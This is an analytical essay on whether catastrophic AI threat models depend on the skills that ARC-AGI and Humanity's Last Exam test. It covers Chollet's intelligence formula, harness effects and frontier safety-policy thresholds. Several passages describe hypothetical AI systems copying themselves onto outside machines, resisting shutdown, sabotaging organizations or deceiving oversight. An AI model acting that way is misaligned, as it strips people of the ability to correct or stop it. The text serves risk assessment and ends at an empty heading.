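# Whether catastrophic AI risks depend on the skills that ARC-AGI and expert exams test

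## The benchmarks, the four threat models and what it means to require a skill

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored in a fixed way so that anyone can compare systems. Two benchmarks feature in much of the public argument about how close AI has come to human intelligence. ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle benchmarks, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to test how well a system handles tasks it has never seen. Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, is an expert exam made up of closed questions that usually only specialists can answer. In separate work on how AI could contribute to a catastrophe, four threat models recur: help with biological weapons, cyber offense, autonomous replication and the automation of AI research.

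AI systems' failure on a hard benchmark is a reason to expect no catastrophe soon only if the low score shows that the systems lack some skill and the catastrophe requires that skill. Either claim could be false. For years the best models could not solve colored-grid puzzles that an untrained adult finishes in half a minute. It is hard to picture such a system bringing down a power grid, but the puzzle scores are evidence against that risk only if they show that the system lacks a skill the attack would require.

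By December 2026, AI systems have largely solved ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam is near three quarters, so the question now also covers whichever unsolved benchmark comes next. One candidate is ARC-AGI-4. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle series, plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

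### The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 gives the test-taker a few pairs of colored grids, usually three to five. Each pair shows a grid before and after a change. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tasks. In one, the change extracts a colored checkerboard from a gray background. In the other, red line segments act as mirrors, and the test-taker must draw the reflections of the diamond shapes beside them. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the examples alone, apply it to a new grid and produce the answer cell by cell. Two attempts are allowed, and a partly correct answer earns no credit.

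The puzzles need no schooling, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and a sense of small numbers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The puzzles are meant to test fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about what is new, rather than crystallized intelligence, the use of knowledge and skill one already has. Chollet goes further and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but chains rules together, so that a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, or makes a rule depend on its context. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

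The common claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI puzzles is true of panels, where at least one member solves each puzzle. Individuals score lower. According to figures that Vahdati and colleagues collect, the average online worker in one study solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and the average participant in the ARC-AGI-2 trials scored 60%. Many people who would score well below 100% are capable of serious harm, so causing such harm is unlikely to require a perfect score.

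ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzle with a game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in sixteen colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions explaining what the keys do or what counts as winning. A language model receives the frames as text and is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and that it must reply with its next action. It has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

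The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people who were also meeting the game for the first time. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level the human baseline is the action count of a good middling finisher, for instance the third best of five. If *h* is that baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI system took, then

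level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with the ratio *h*/*a* capped at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot swamp the rest. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels weigh more. In a game of five levels the last one makes up a third of the total and the first only a fifteenth, and a system that stops after four levels can get at most two thirds, however quick it was.

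Only moves in the game count towards the score, so a system can think for as long as it likes without penalty. The testers stop a run once the system has used about five times the human number of actions on a level, so a level finished just inside the limit still earns about 4%. The leading models scored under 1% at launch, so they were leaving most levels unfinished, not just finishing them slowly. Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, because a system could win every level of every game with twice the human number of actions and score only 25%. That score could understate the danger, since an intruder who needs twice as many tries as a skilled human still gets in, unless the extra tries set off an alarm.

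### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam tests extensive knowledge, which ARC-AGI tries to exclude. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organized the exam because older ones had become too easy for AI models. Models were scoring above 90% on the most popular ones, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper on the exam.

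*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces the exam of the same name, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, with mathematics the largest. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The rewards were co-authorship and a share of a $500,000 prize pool. One sample question requires translating a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script. Another is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird.

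Each contributor's draft question was first tested on several leading models of the time. A question with a short exact answer went on to human review only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go on if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate training in the field checked and refined these questions, and in a second round the organizers and the best reviewers decided which to keep.

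Grading is simpler because every question has a single, checkable answer. The model gives its answer and states how confident it is, and a second language model compares the answer with the reference, accepting equivalent forms.

Because the organizers removed the questions that 2024 models could answer, those models were bound to score badly, and their low scores were not independent evidence of how little they knew. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

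The organizers barred questions about weapons of mass destruction, so the exam deliberately omits the specialist knowledge closest to one of the four threats. Phan and colleagues also cautioned that a high score would show expert performance on closed academic questions, not the ability to do research independently. The exam is also too broad for any human to pass in full, because no one is at once a classicist, an ornithologist and a specialist in several branches of mathematics. A person with dangerous expertise has it in one or two fields, so a total score over a hundred subjects is a poor guide to whether a system is strong in the relevant field.

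### Four routes to catastrophe

A threat model is an account of how an AI capability could lead to serious harm, with the steps between.

In the biological weapons threat model, people cause the harm with help from an AI system. The system could give someone who wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but could not do it alone, enough help to succeed. It could also help a group that already has the skills do something worse than it otherwise could. Researchers try to measure this help as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

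In cyber offense, an AI system finds weaknesses in software and uses them to break into computers, for a human attacker or on its own. The harm could be catastrophic if the targets were hospitals, banks or power supplies, or if there were too many attacks for defenders to keep up with.

Autonomous replication means that a system obtains money and computing power, copies itself onto machines outside its developer's control and keeps itself running there. Even if the copying itself did little damage, people might no longer be able to switch the system off or correct it, whatever it did next.

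Automated AI research is the least direct of the four threats. AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems, progress speeds up, and dangerous abilities arrive faster than developers and governments can test or prepare for them. Whoever controls the process might also gain a very large lead.

How much skill each of these threats requires depends on the version. A beginner may need a system to explain established science patiently, while an expert team may want it to help make something no one has made before. AI research includes both running thousands of well-specified experiments and having the idea that makes the current approach obsolete. A skill can therefore be indispensable to the most ambitious version of a threat and irrelevant to a less ambitious one. Any argument that an unsolved benchmark is reassuring has to address the less ambitious versions that would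 still be catastrophic.

### Four relations between a skill and a danger

The question "Does a catastrophe need this skill?" can mean several things, and an analogy helps to distinguish them. A delivery firm might ask whether its couriers need to be able to read a map.

Map-reading is *necessary* if no courier delivers parcels to the right door without it. It is *sufficient* if every courier who can read maps does so. It is *helpful* if teaching a courier to read maps, and changing nothing else, gets more parcels delivered. It may also just *grow alongside* good delivery, if experience makes couriers better at both and map lessons alone would not improve delivery.

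Suppose a courier, Ana, cannot read a map but delivers every parcel because she knows the streets by heart. Her case alone refutes the claim that map-reading is necessary, even if a hundred of her colleagues get lost without a map. It does not refute the other three claims. Map-reading could still be sufficient, because that claim concerns only couriers who can read maps. It could still be helpful, even to Ana, if the firm sends her to an unfamiliar district. And skill with maps may still correlate with delivery rates across the whole staff, with Ana as an exception.

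A single AI system that had a dangerous ability but lacked the skill a benchmark tests would show that the danger does not require the skill. It would not show that the skill is harmless or that the benchmark is useless for forecasting. Even if we generously assume that the score measures the skill correctly, a low score supports quite different conclusions under each of the four relations.

| Relation of the skill to the danger | What it means | What follows if the benchmark is unsolved |
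|---|---|---|
| Necessary | No system has the dangerous ability without the skill | The danger has not arrived |
| Sufficient | Every system with the skill has the dangerous ability | Nothing; the danger may have come by another route |
| Helpful | Adding the skill, all else equal, makes the harm likelier or worse | The danger is smaller than it would be with the skill, by an unknown amount |
| Growing alongside | Both tend to rise together, for instance because models get larger | A rough hint, good only while the same cause drives both |

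Only the first row supports the inference from "unsolved" to "safe for now". In practice, forecasters mostly rely on the last row. But a developer can train a model hard on one kind of work, such as programming, and raise that ability without moving the puzzle score much, so forecasters who follow the old trend would get no warning.

The discussion so far treats a skill as something a system either has or lacks, but benchmarks report percentages. A claim that a threat requires a skill should therefore say how much of it is required. The claim that cyber offense requires 85% on ARC-AGI-2 is substantive, and much easier to refute than the near-truism that cyber offense requires some ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

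### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose the firm concluded that Ana couldn't read maps from a written test whose type was too small for her eyes, and that she reads maps perfectly well with her glasses on. Then the firm was wrong about her skill, and she was never a counterexample. The same kind of error undermines both the person who infers that an AI system is safe from its low score and the person who cites a dangerous system's low score as proof that the danger doesn't require the skill.

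Testers have run the same model on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with different harnesses, which makes the effect of a harness unusually easy to isolate. A harness is the software that gives a model memory, tools and turns during a test. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from a team at Duke University. On a second game it scored 0.0% both ways. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that the models could perceive the grids well enough, and that a harness built around known games does not carry over to new ones. The second point is a good reason not to credit the model with the whole 97.1%, since the Duke researchers had worked with some of the public games and the score partly reflects their ingenuity.

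GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness and 38.3% after its developer changed two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record as the record grew long. With the new settings, the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of older material. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

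ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found the effect on private games, which developers do not get to see. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. This check matters because OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score and the public games are easier than the private ones. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every customer.

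Which harness is fair depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize uses a plain, uniform harness to compare developers on equal terms, and believes that a truly general system should manage with it. Equal terms matter less when assessing danger, because an attacker, or a company that wants to automate its own research, will use whatever software gets the best results out of the model. Such an assessment depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks a skill.

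High scores can also mislead, because a system that has seen many similar puzzles may pass without much ability to handle new ones. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grid puzzles, the Foundation found that the model used ARC-AGI's numbering of colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. It concluded that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training, and believes that leading models had in effect practiced for the first two benchmarks, by accident or design.

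A model may be able to do something without doing it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in families of four related prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four prompts right in only 85.8% of families.

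Which of those figures matters depends on the threat. If failures have no consequences and a success is easy to recognize, a system that succeeds at a task only 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in sixty independent tries. An attacker looking for a way into a network may be in roughly that position. But a system that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, has only about a 36% chance of completing twenty steps in a row. A system that had to keep itself funded and running for months on machines it did not own would face something more like this second problem, although it would do much better than the calculation suggests if it noticed and repaired its own errors.

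## Theory: is efficient learning or accumulated skill what makes a system dangerous?

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how efficiently a system learns, rather than how much it can already do. An unsolved ARC-AGI benchmark is therefore reassuring only if a system has to learn efficiently to be dangerous. A system that learns inefficiently could still be dangerous if the skills it acquired in training are enough.

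### Chollet's definition of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) treats skill, meaning how well a system does a task, as the output of intelligence. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it has not seen before. In people, the two tend to go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could probably have learned something else instead. A machine's chess skill may come from its programmers, or from more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet calls this "buying" skill, and we can infer little from it about what else the machine could learn.

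Chollet's formula has a fairly simple form if we assume that every successful course of training is alike:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *w* × *p* × *D* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *w* is the value the evaluator places on reaching the required skill at a task, and *p* is the probability that the system reaches that skill through training.

*D* is the generalization difficulty, or how far the real task departs from the practice. Suppose a programmer has the untrained system and the shortest program that handles all the practice cases perfectly, and needs the shortest program that would do the real task well enough. *D* is the fraction of this second program that the programmer would still have to write. It ranges from 0, if the practice solution works unchanged, to 1.

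Chollet gives an example with two practice cases: −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if positive", but it fails on the next case, −0.1, for which the right label is "true". A longer program that stores both practice cases and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Handling unfamiliar cases often requires keeping information that seemed useless during practice.

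*P* stands for priors, the fraction of the ideal program that the untrained system already contains. *E* is experience, the relevant new information that training offers, measured on the same scale. Information that a slow learner misses counts again the next time it appears, so *E* can grow far beyond 1.

No general method can compute the length of a shortest program, so nobody can calculate *I* exactly for a real system. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and does not claim that it is the one true definition. Because *I* is an average over many tasks, a system with a low value can still be highly skilled at one of them.

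### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose, using invented numbers, that systems A and B each learn to open a particular model of lock. They have the same priors, and the locks on real doors differ from the practice locks by the same amount for both systems. Both are sure to reach the required skill, so *p* is 1, and we also set *w* to 1. A learns quickly, while B has to repeat the same lessons and ends up with a hundred times as much experience.

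| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (*P*) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience (*E*) | 0.4 | 40 |
| Generalization difficulty (*D*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intelligence at this task | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 / 40.1 ≈ 0.012 |
| Doors with this lock that it can open | All | All |

The formula gives A a score about eighty times higher than B's, but B is just as dangerous to anyone whose door has that lock. A third system whose designers had built in the whole skill would also open the door, but it would score zero because *D* is 0 when there is nothing left to generalize.

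Real systems can differ by even more. Vahdati and colleagues report that ARC-AGI systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But their figure comes from an analysis of cost, and Chollet's formula counts only information, not computing costs.

None of this is a flaw in the definition, because Chollet wants to steer research towards systems that can handle what their designers did not foresee, and B would be a poor starting point for that. He also grants that skill is the right thing to measure when the goal is only to do the task as specified. The dispute about danger is largely about how often causing a catastrophe is that kind of task.

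### The argument that danger requires efficient learning

The difference between A and B begins to matter when someone changes the lock. Suppose A needs one day to learn to open a new model of lock, B needs a hundred, and householders switch models every thirty days. A can then open doors on 29 days out of 30, and B never can.

Defenders do change their methods. Chollet describes OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, but within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a limited version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

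A real target will contain things that no one foresaw, even before anyone reacts. Chollet distinguishes local generalization, which handles new examples of a familiar task, from broad generalization, which handles surprises across a whole category of tasks. An attacker in an unfamiliar network, with odd equipment and no manual, seems to need broad generalization. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2025), took failure on even the first ARC-AGI benchmark to mean a near-total inability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. If that is right, a system that fails the benchmark should get stuck at the first surprise it meets.

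Language models show some signs of this brittleness. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2025 study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that some of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. The article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

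The argument that efficient learning is what makes a system dangerous is most persuasive for the largest harms. A theft may be over before anyone notices, but a harm that builds up over months gives thousands of people time to patch their software, isolate infected machines and unplug others. Each countermeasure makes the situation less like anything in the training data, so a system that relies on stored skill would eventually lack the skills it needs.

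### The argument that stored skill is enough

B could cut its hundred days of practice to a few if a hundred copies practiced at once and pooled what they learned. B could also practice on the new lock before shops sold it. OpenAI Five got its 45,000 years of practice in far less time by playing many games in parallel. Chollet defines efficiency by how much information a learner needs, so a very inefficient learner can still learn in a short time if it has enough computers.

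Given enough practice, a system can become skilled with hardly any ability to generalize. Chollet gives the example of a table that stores past situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, the system looks up the most similar stored one and takes the action listed for it. With unlimited practice data, such a system could master any video game.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train a model to be skilled even at the puzzles. A model writes new puzzles, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. The loop can run to millions of puzzles. After that, few new puzzles differ much from ones the model has practiced, so it has little left to work out during the test. The Foundation believes that leading models practiced this way for the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks. Chollet designed the original to stop developers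 from getting a high score through training. If training can produce skill there, it can presumably produce skill at many harmful tasks that nobody designed to resist it, as long as practice takes few resources and answers are easy to check.

Many harms also come from repeating work that people have already done. Criminals often break into computers through flaws that the manufacturer fixed long ago, because the owner never installed the fix. A system can explain established science to a beginner without being able to discover anything new. A person working with the system can also do much of the adapting.

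OpenAI Five is weaker evidence for the defenders than it seems. The public found its weaknesses only after it had beaten top players, and they could fail as many times as they liked while searching, which a hospital under attack can't do.

Listing the abilities a human attacker relies on doesn't show that a machine needs all of them. In the 1970s, for example, many people thought that chess required the full range of human reasoning, because human players use so much of it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997 without most of those abilities.

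Efficient learning probably matters most for a system that has to hold out for months against people trying to stop it. It matters much less if the harm is quick, or if a human accomplice can deal with surprises.

### What reasoning models can automate

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they can automate work in any domain that the underlying model knows well enough and that is verifiable, meaning there is an exact check on whether an answer is right. Programming is the standard example of a verifiable domain, since a computer can run the code and test it.

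Training in a verifiable domain such as mathematics can also give a model the skill to produce new results, even if the model scores low on puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, but OpenAI reports that it had solved long-open mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Its training data can't have contained those proofs, because nobody had found them.

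The Foundation finds it strange that a model's ability to reason depends on its knowledge of a subject, because it thinks human reasoning does not. But human reasoning may depend on knowledge too, since a brilliant lawyer can't diagnose a faulty jet engine without first learning about engines. The lawyer could still learn from far less text than a language model needs.

This is also why the Foundation considers the phrase "jagged intelligence" imprecise. The phrase describes systems that excel at some tasks and fail at others that people find no harder, and the Yale Review emphasizes how unexpected the failures are. The Foundation thinks performance still depends on task-specific training, except that models now train on chains of reasoning for a task instead of on the literal task data. If so, a system's strengths should be partly predictable. They should appear where developers have paid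 for knowledge and for ways to check answers, and the Foundation expects investment to go first to domains where it is feasible and profitable.

Applying these conditions to the four threats is an inference that goes beyond anything in the Foundation's paper.

Cyber offense best fits the view that accumulated skill makes a system dangerous. Public code and writing about security are plentiful, and a computer can often tell whether an attempt worked, so we should expect offensive skill to grow quickly even if ARC-AGI scores don't improve. Staying hidden is harder to practice, because an intruder may not find out that someone has noticed.

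AI research is partly verifiable. A machine can measure whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors, and AI developers have an obvious reason to pay to automate work that can be checked this way. It is much harder to check whether a research direction was a good choice, since the answer may take years and depend partly on luck. The conditions therefore predict early automation of experiments and engineering, but they are less useful for predicting whether people or AI will come up with the next major idea.

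A system can practice some parts of autonomous replication more easily than others. It can check whether a copy of a program runs, and income gives it slow, noisy feedback. But it could hardly rehearse a long contest with people who are trying to shut it down. If weak learning protects us from any of the four threats, it is probably autonomous replication.

In biology, models can learn a great deal from the published literature, but no program can reliably check what will happen in a living organism or when an inexperienced person does the work, which suggests slower automation. That is less reassuring when a person does the physical work and the system only explains and advises. But the Foundation itself expects many scientific fields, including drug discovery, to be highly automatable because they are mechanistic.

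This reassurance is limited because the Foundation describes its conditions as sufficient for automation but does not say that they are necessary. The conditions are a reason to expect rapid progress in cyber offense, but they don't guarantee slow progress elsewhere.

### Are language models mostly crystallized intelligence?

In a related debate, the online essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* uses the psychologists' terms to suggest that language models (LLMs) are much better at building up crystallized intelligence than fluid intelligence. Its author once thought that a human-level score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, would mean that AI had reached general intelligence, but models then did very well on it while remaining mediocre at many other things.

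If the suggestion is right, abilities will grow fastest where training data are cheap to produce. Code and mathematics would improve quickly because computers can generate endless problems and check the answers. The author thinks AI is already superhuman in parts of cybersecurity. Medicine and the biology of living organisms would improve more slowly because the data have to come from experiments. The Foundation's account is similar, although the essay puts more weight on the cost of data.

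The author describes two possibilities for AI research. Models might make researchers much more productive while progress still waits for expensive experiments and expert judgment, so that even a tenfold speedup takes years of effort. Or models might absorb the principles of the field well enough to surpass the best human researchers. In either case, the author expects the research to lead eventually, and probably soon, to systems with superhuman fluid intelligence. This makes the claim that danger requires efficient learning less reassuring, because systems that learn poorly could help build ones that learn well.

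The author sees weak fluid intelligence as good news while it lasts, because a system that reasons poorly in new situations would struggle to deceive several layers of oversight. One reader replied that this weakness could make the eventual outcome worse, because slow progress would push developers to look for a more efficient kind of system. When they found one, abilities could jump, and safety methods developed on today's models might no longer work.

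The evidence is mixed, and the author gives only about a 20% chance that this dynamic seriously slows AI down. Models have become much better at chess since 2023, although the number of chess games in their general training data has probably not changed much. They also improve when they have longer to think, which would be odd if they only retrieved stored answers. But one reader pointed out that GPT-5.5 used roughly 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (fragments of text) on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and suspects that some brute force is still involved.

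Some of the disagreement is about what "fluid intelligence" means. *Knowledge Reasoning and Superintelligence* defines crystallized intelligence as the performance a system achieves with very little thinking, and fluid intelligence as the improvement from thinking at full capacity. By that definition, a reasoning model that solves a hard problem after an hour has plenty of fluid intelligence, but by Chollet's it might have little if it needed enormous amounts of practice to learn to reason that way.

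Another reply to the essay is that diverse training may turn exploring and learning from context into stored skills, which further blurs the distinction between learning and skill. A developer could then use training in advance to give a system some of the ability to handle surprises. If that works well enough, the objection that stored skill runs out becomes much weaker, because the system's stored skills include a way to learn new ones.

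### Whether the puzzles measure efficient learning

Critics object that Chollet's approach ties general intelligence to one class of puzzle. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that ARC-AGI tasks are a tiny and unusually easy part of the range of possible problems. A solver can test as many candidate rules as it likes on the examples. This trial and error fails when a situation is too complex to simulate or the system must act faster than a simulation can run. The paper considers this weakness inherent in the format.

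One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence and concludes that they measure different quantities. A system can therefore be generally intelligent under one definition and not under another, even when everyone agrees on what it can do.

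Someone who objects only to the ARC-AGI puzzles can still accept Chollet's definition of intelligence, because under his formula the evaluator chooses the tasks, and ARC-AGI was only one attempt to apply it. Chollet suggested another test, which would train a system on one video game and measure how much practice it needs on related games that its developers have never seen. He also acknowledged weaknesses in ARC-AGI, including that nobody had established what a score predicts outside the test.

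A correct answer may also reflect less learning than it seems to. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether five leading models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 could use a puzzle's rule in other ways. The models had to write the rule as a program, recognize valid examples, invent a new one, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On public training puzzles, the share of puzzles on which a model succeeded at all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. On fifty new puzzles, that share was only 1% to 8%.

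The test is strict, because a model that gets any of the five parts wrong fails the puzzle, and the researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort. For the new puzzles, they checked only that at least one colleague could produce the correct grid, which does not show how often people would pass all five parts. Still, the models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly, which a person who understood the rule would seldom do. However, an attacker may need to use a rule in only one way.

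The later ARC-AGI-3 results make it harder to take comfort in AI systems' poor learning. ARC Prize had expected the systems to keep needing more actions than people, even once they could win the games. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In Chollet's terms, counting actions measures experience but not priors. The designers made the games unfamiliar to limit the help from earlier knowledge, but nobody has measured how much relevant skill Astra brought from training. The result could reflect very efficient learning, a large store of general problem-solving skill, or both.

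The games are small, though, and have fixed rules and goals, so a score, high or low, doesn't measure how a system would cope with a defender who changes the rules in response.

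## Document analysis: which skills published threat models and safety policies name

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies describing which abilities would make an AI model dangerous, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for such abilities. Every policy in its original comparison, from August 2024, used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. If these companies believed that a catastrophe required skill at unfamiliar puzzles or very wide expert knowledge, we would expect to find that requirement in their thresholds.

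The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most because these companies build the strongest public models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

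### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

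OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds for biology concern help for beginners, and neither requires the model to invent anything. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold is nearly the same. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

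The upper thresholds do mention novelty. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can do all the work on a new or already regulated threat without a human. Anthropic's upper threshold is about scarce expertise. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

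Of the two companies, only OpenAI has a separate threshold for cyber offense. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The harm OpenAI associates with this level is a larger volume of the attacks that already happen. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI adds that novel operations are usually the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. This is the clearest support in either policy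 for the view that the worst dangers require a system to handle novelty. But OpenAI's definition of High also involves severe harm, and a model can reach that level by repeating familiar attacks on a larger scale.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI research if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it enables OpenAI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and to keep up that pace for several months.

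Anthropic also gives two ways to cross its threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling progress is a much stricter condition than doubling each researcher's output, since twice the output does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

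A July 2026 revision made the condition stricter still. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept AI progress steady, however slow progress would have been without them. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that this has been hard to define.

These definitions join two conditions with "or", so a skill that appears in only one condition is not necessary for crossing the threshold. A model that automated all the laboratory work on an already regulated agent would be Critical in biology even if it designed nothing new, and one that sped up research fivefold would be Critical even if it were not a superhuman scientist.

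Neither policy has a separate threshold for autonomous replication. Anthropic had one until October 2024, when it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. The company had come to believe that replication ability, at the levels it first considered, did not justify those safeguards. OpenAI treats replication as a research category, meaning a danger it wants to understand better before setting a threshold, because the threat models are not yet mature enough. It defines the ability as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring the resources to maintain itself and expand, and committing illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. The policies are therefore least specific about the threat that, in theory, is most likely to require efficient learning.

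Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organizations that use them, which is a related way to lose control. It requires only "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The rest of the definition covers how much people rely on the system and how many sensitive assets it can reach. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving the same model more access.

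Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover misuse (including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the acceleration of AI research, and misalignment, according to the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reports that version 3, from September 2025, extended safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown or control. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels in some domains, which prompt an assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical, according to the independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Like OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for beginners, the tracked levels cover abilities that fall short of the most extreme but could still cause serious harm.

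### What the companies accept as evidence

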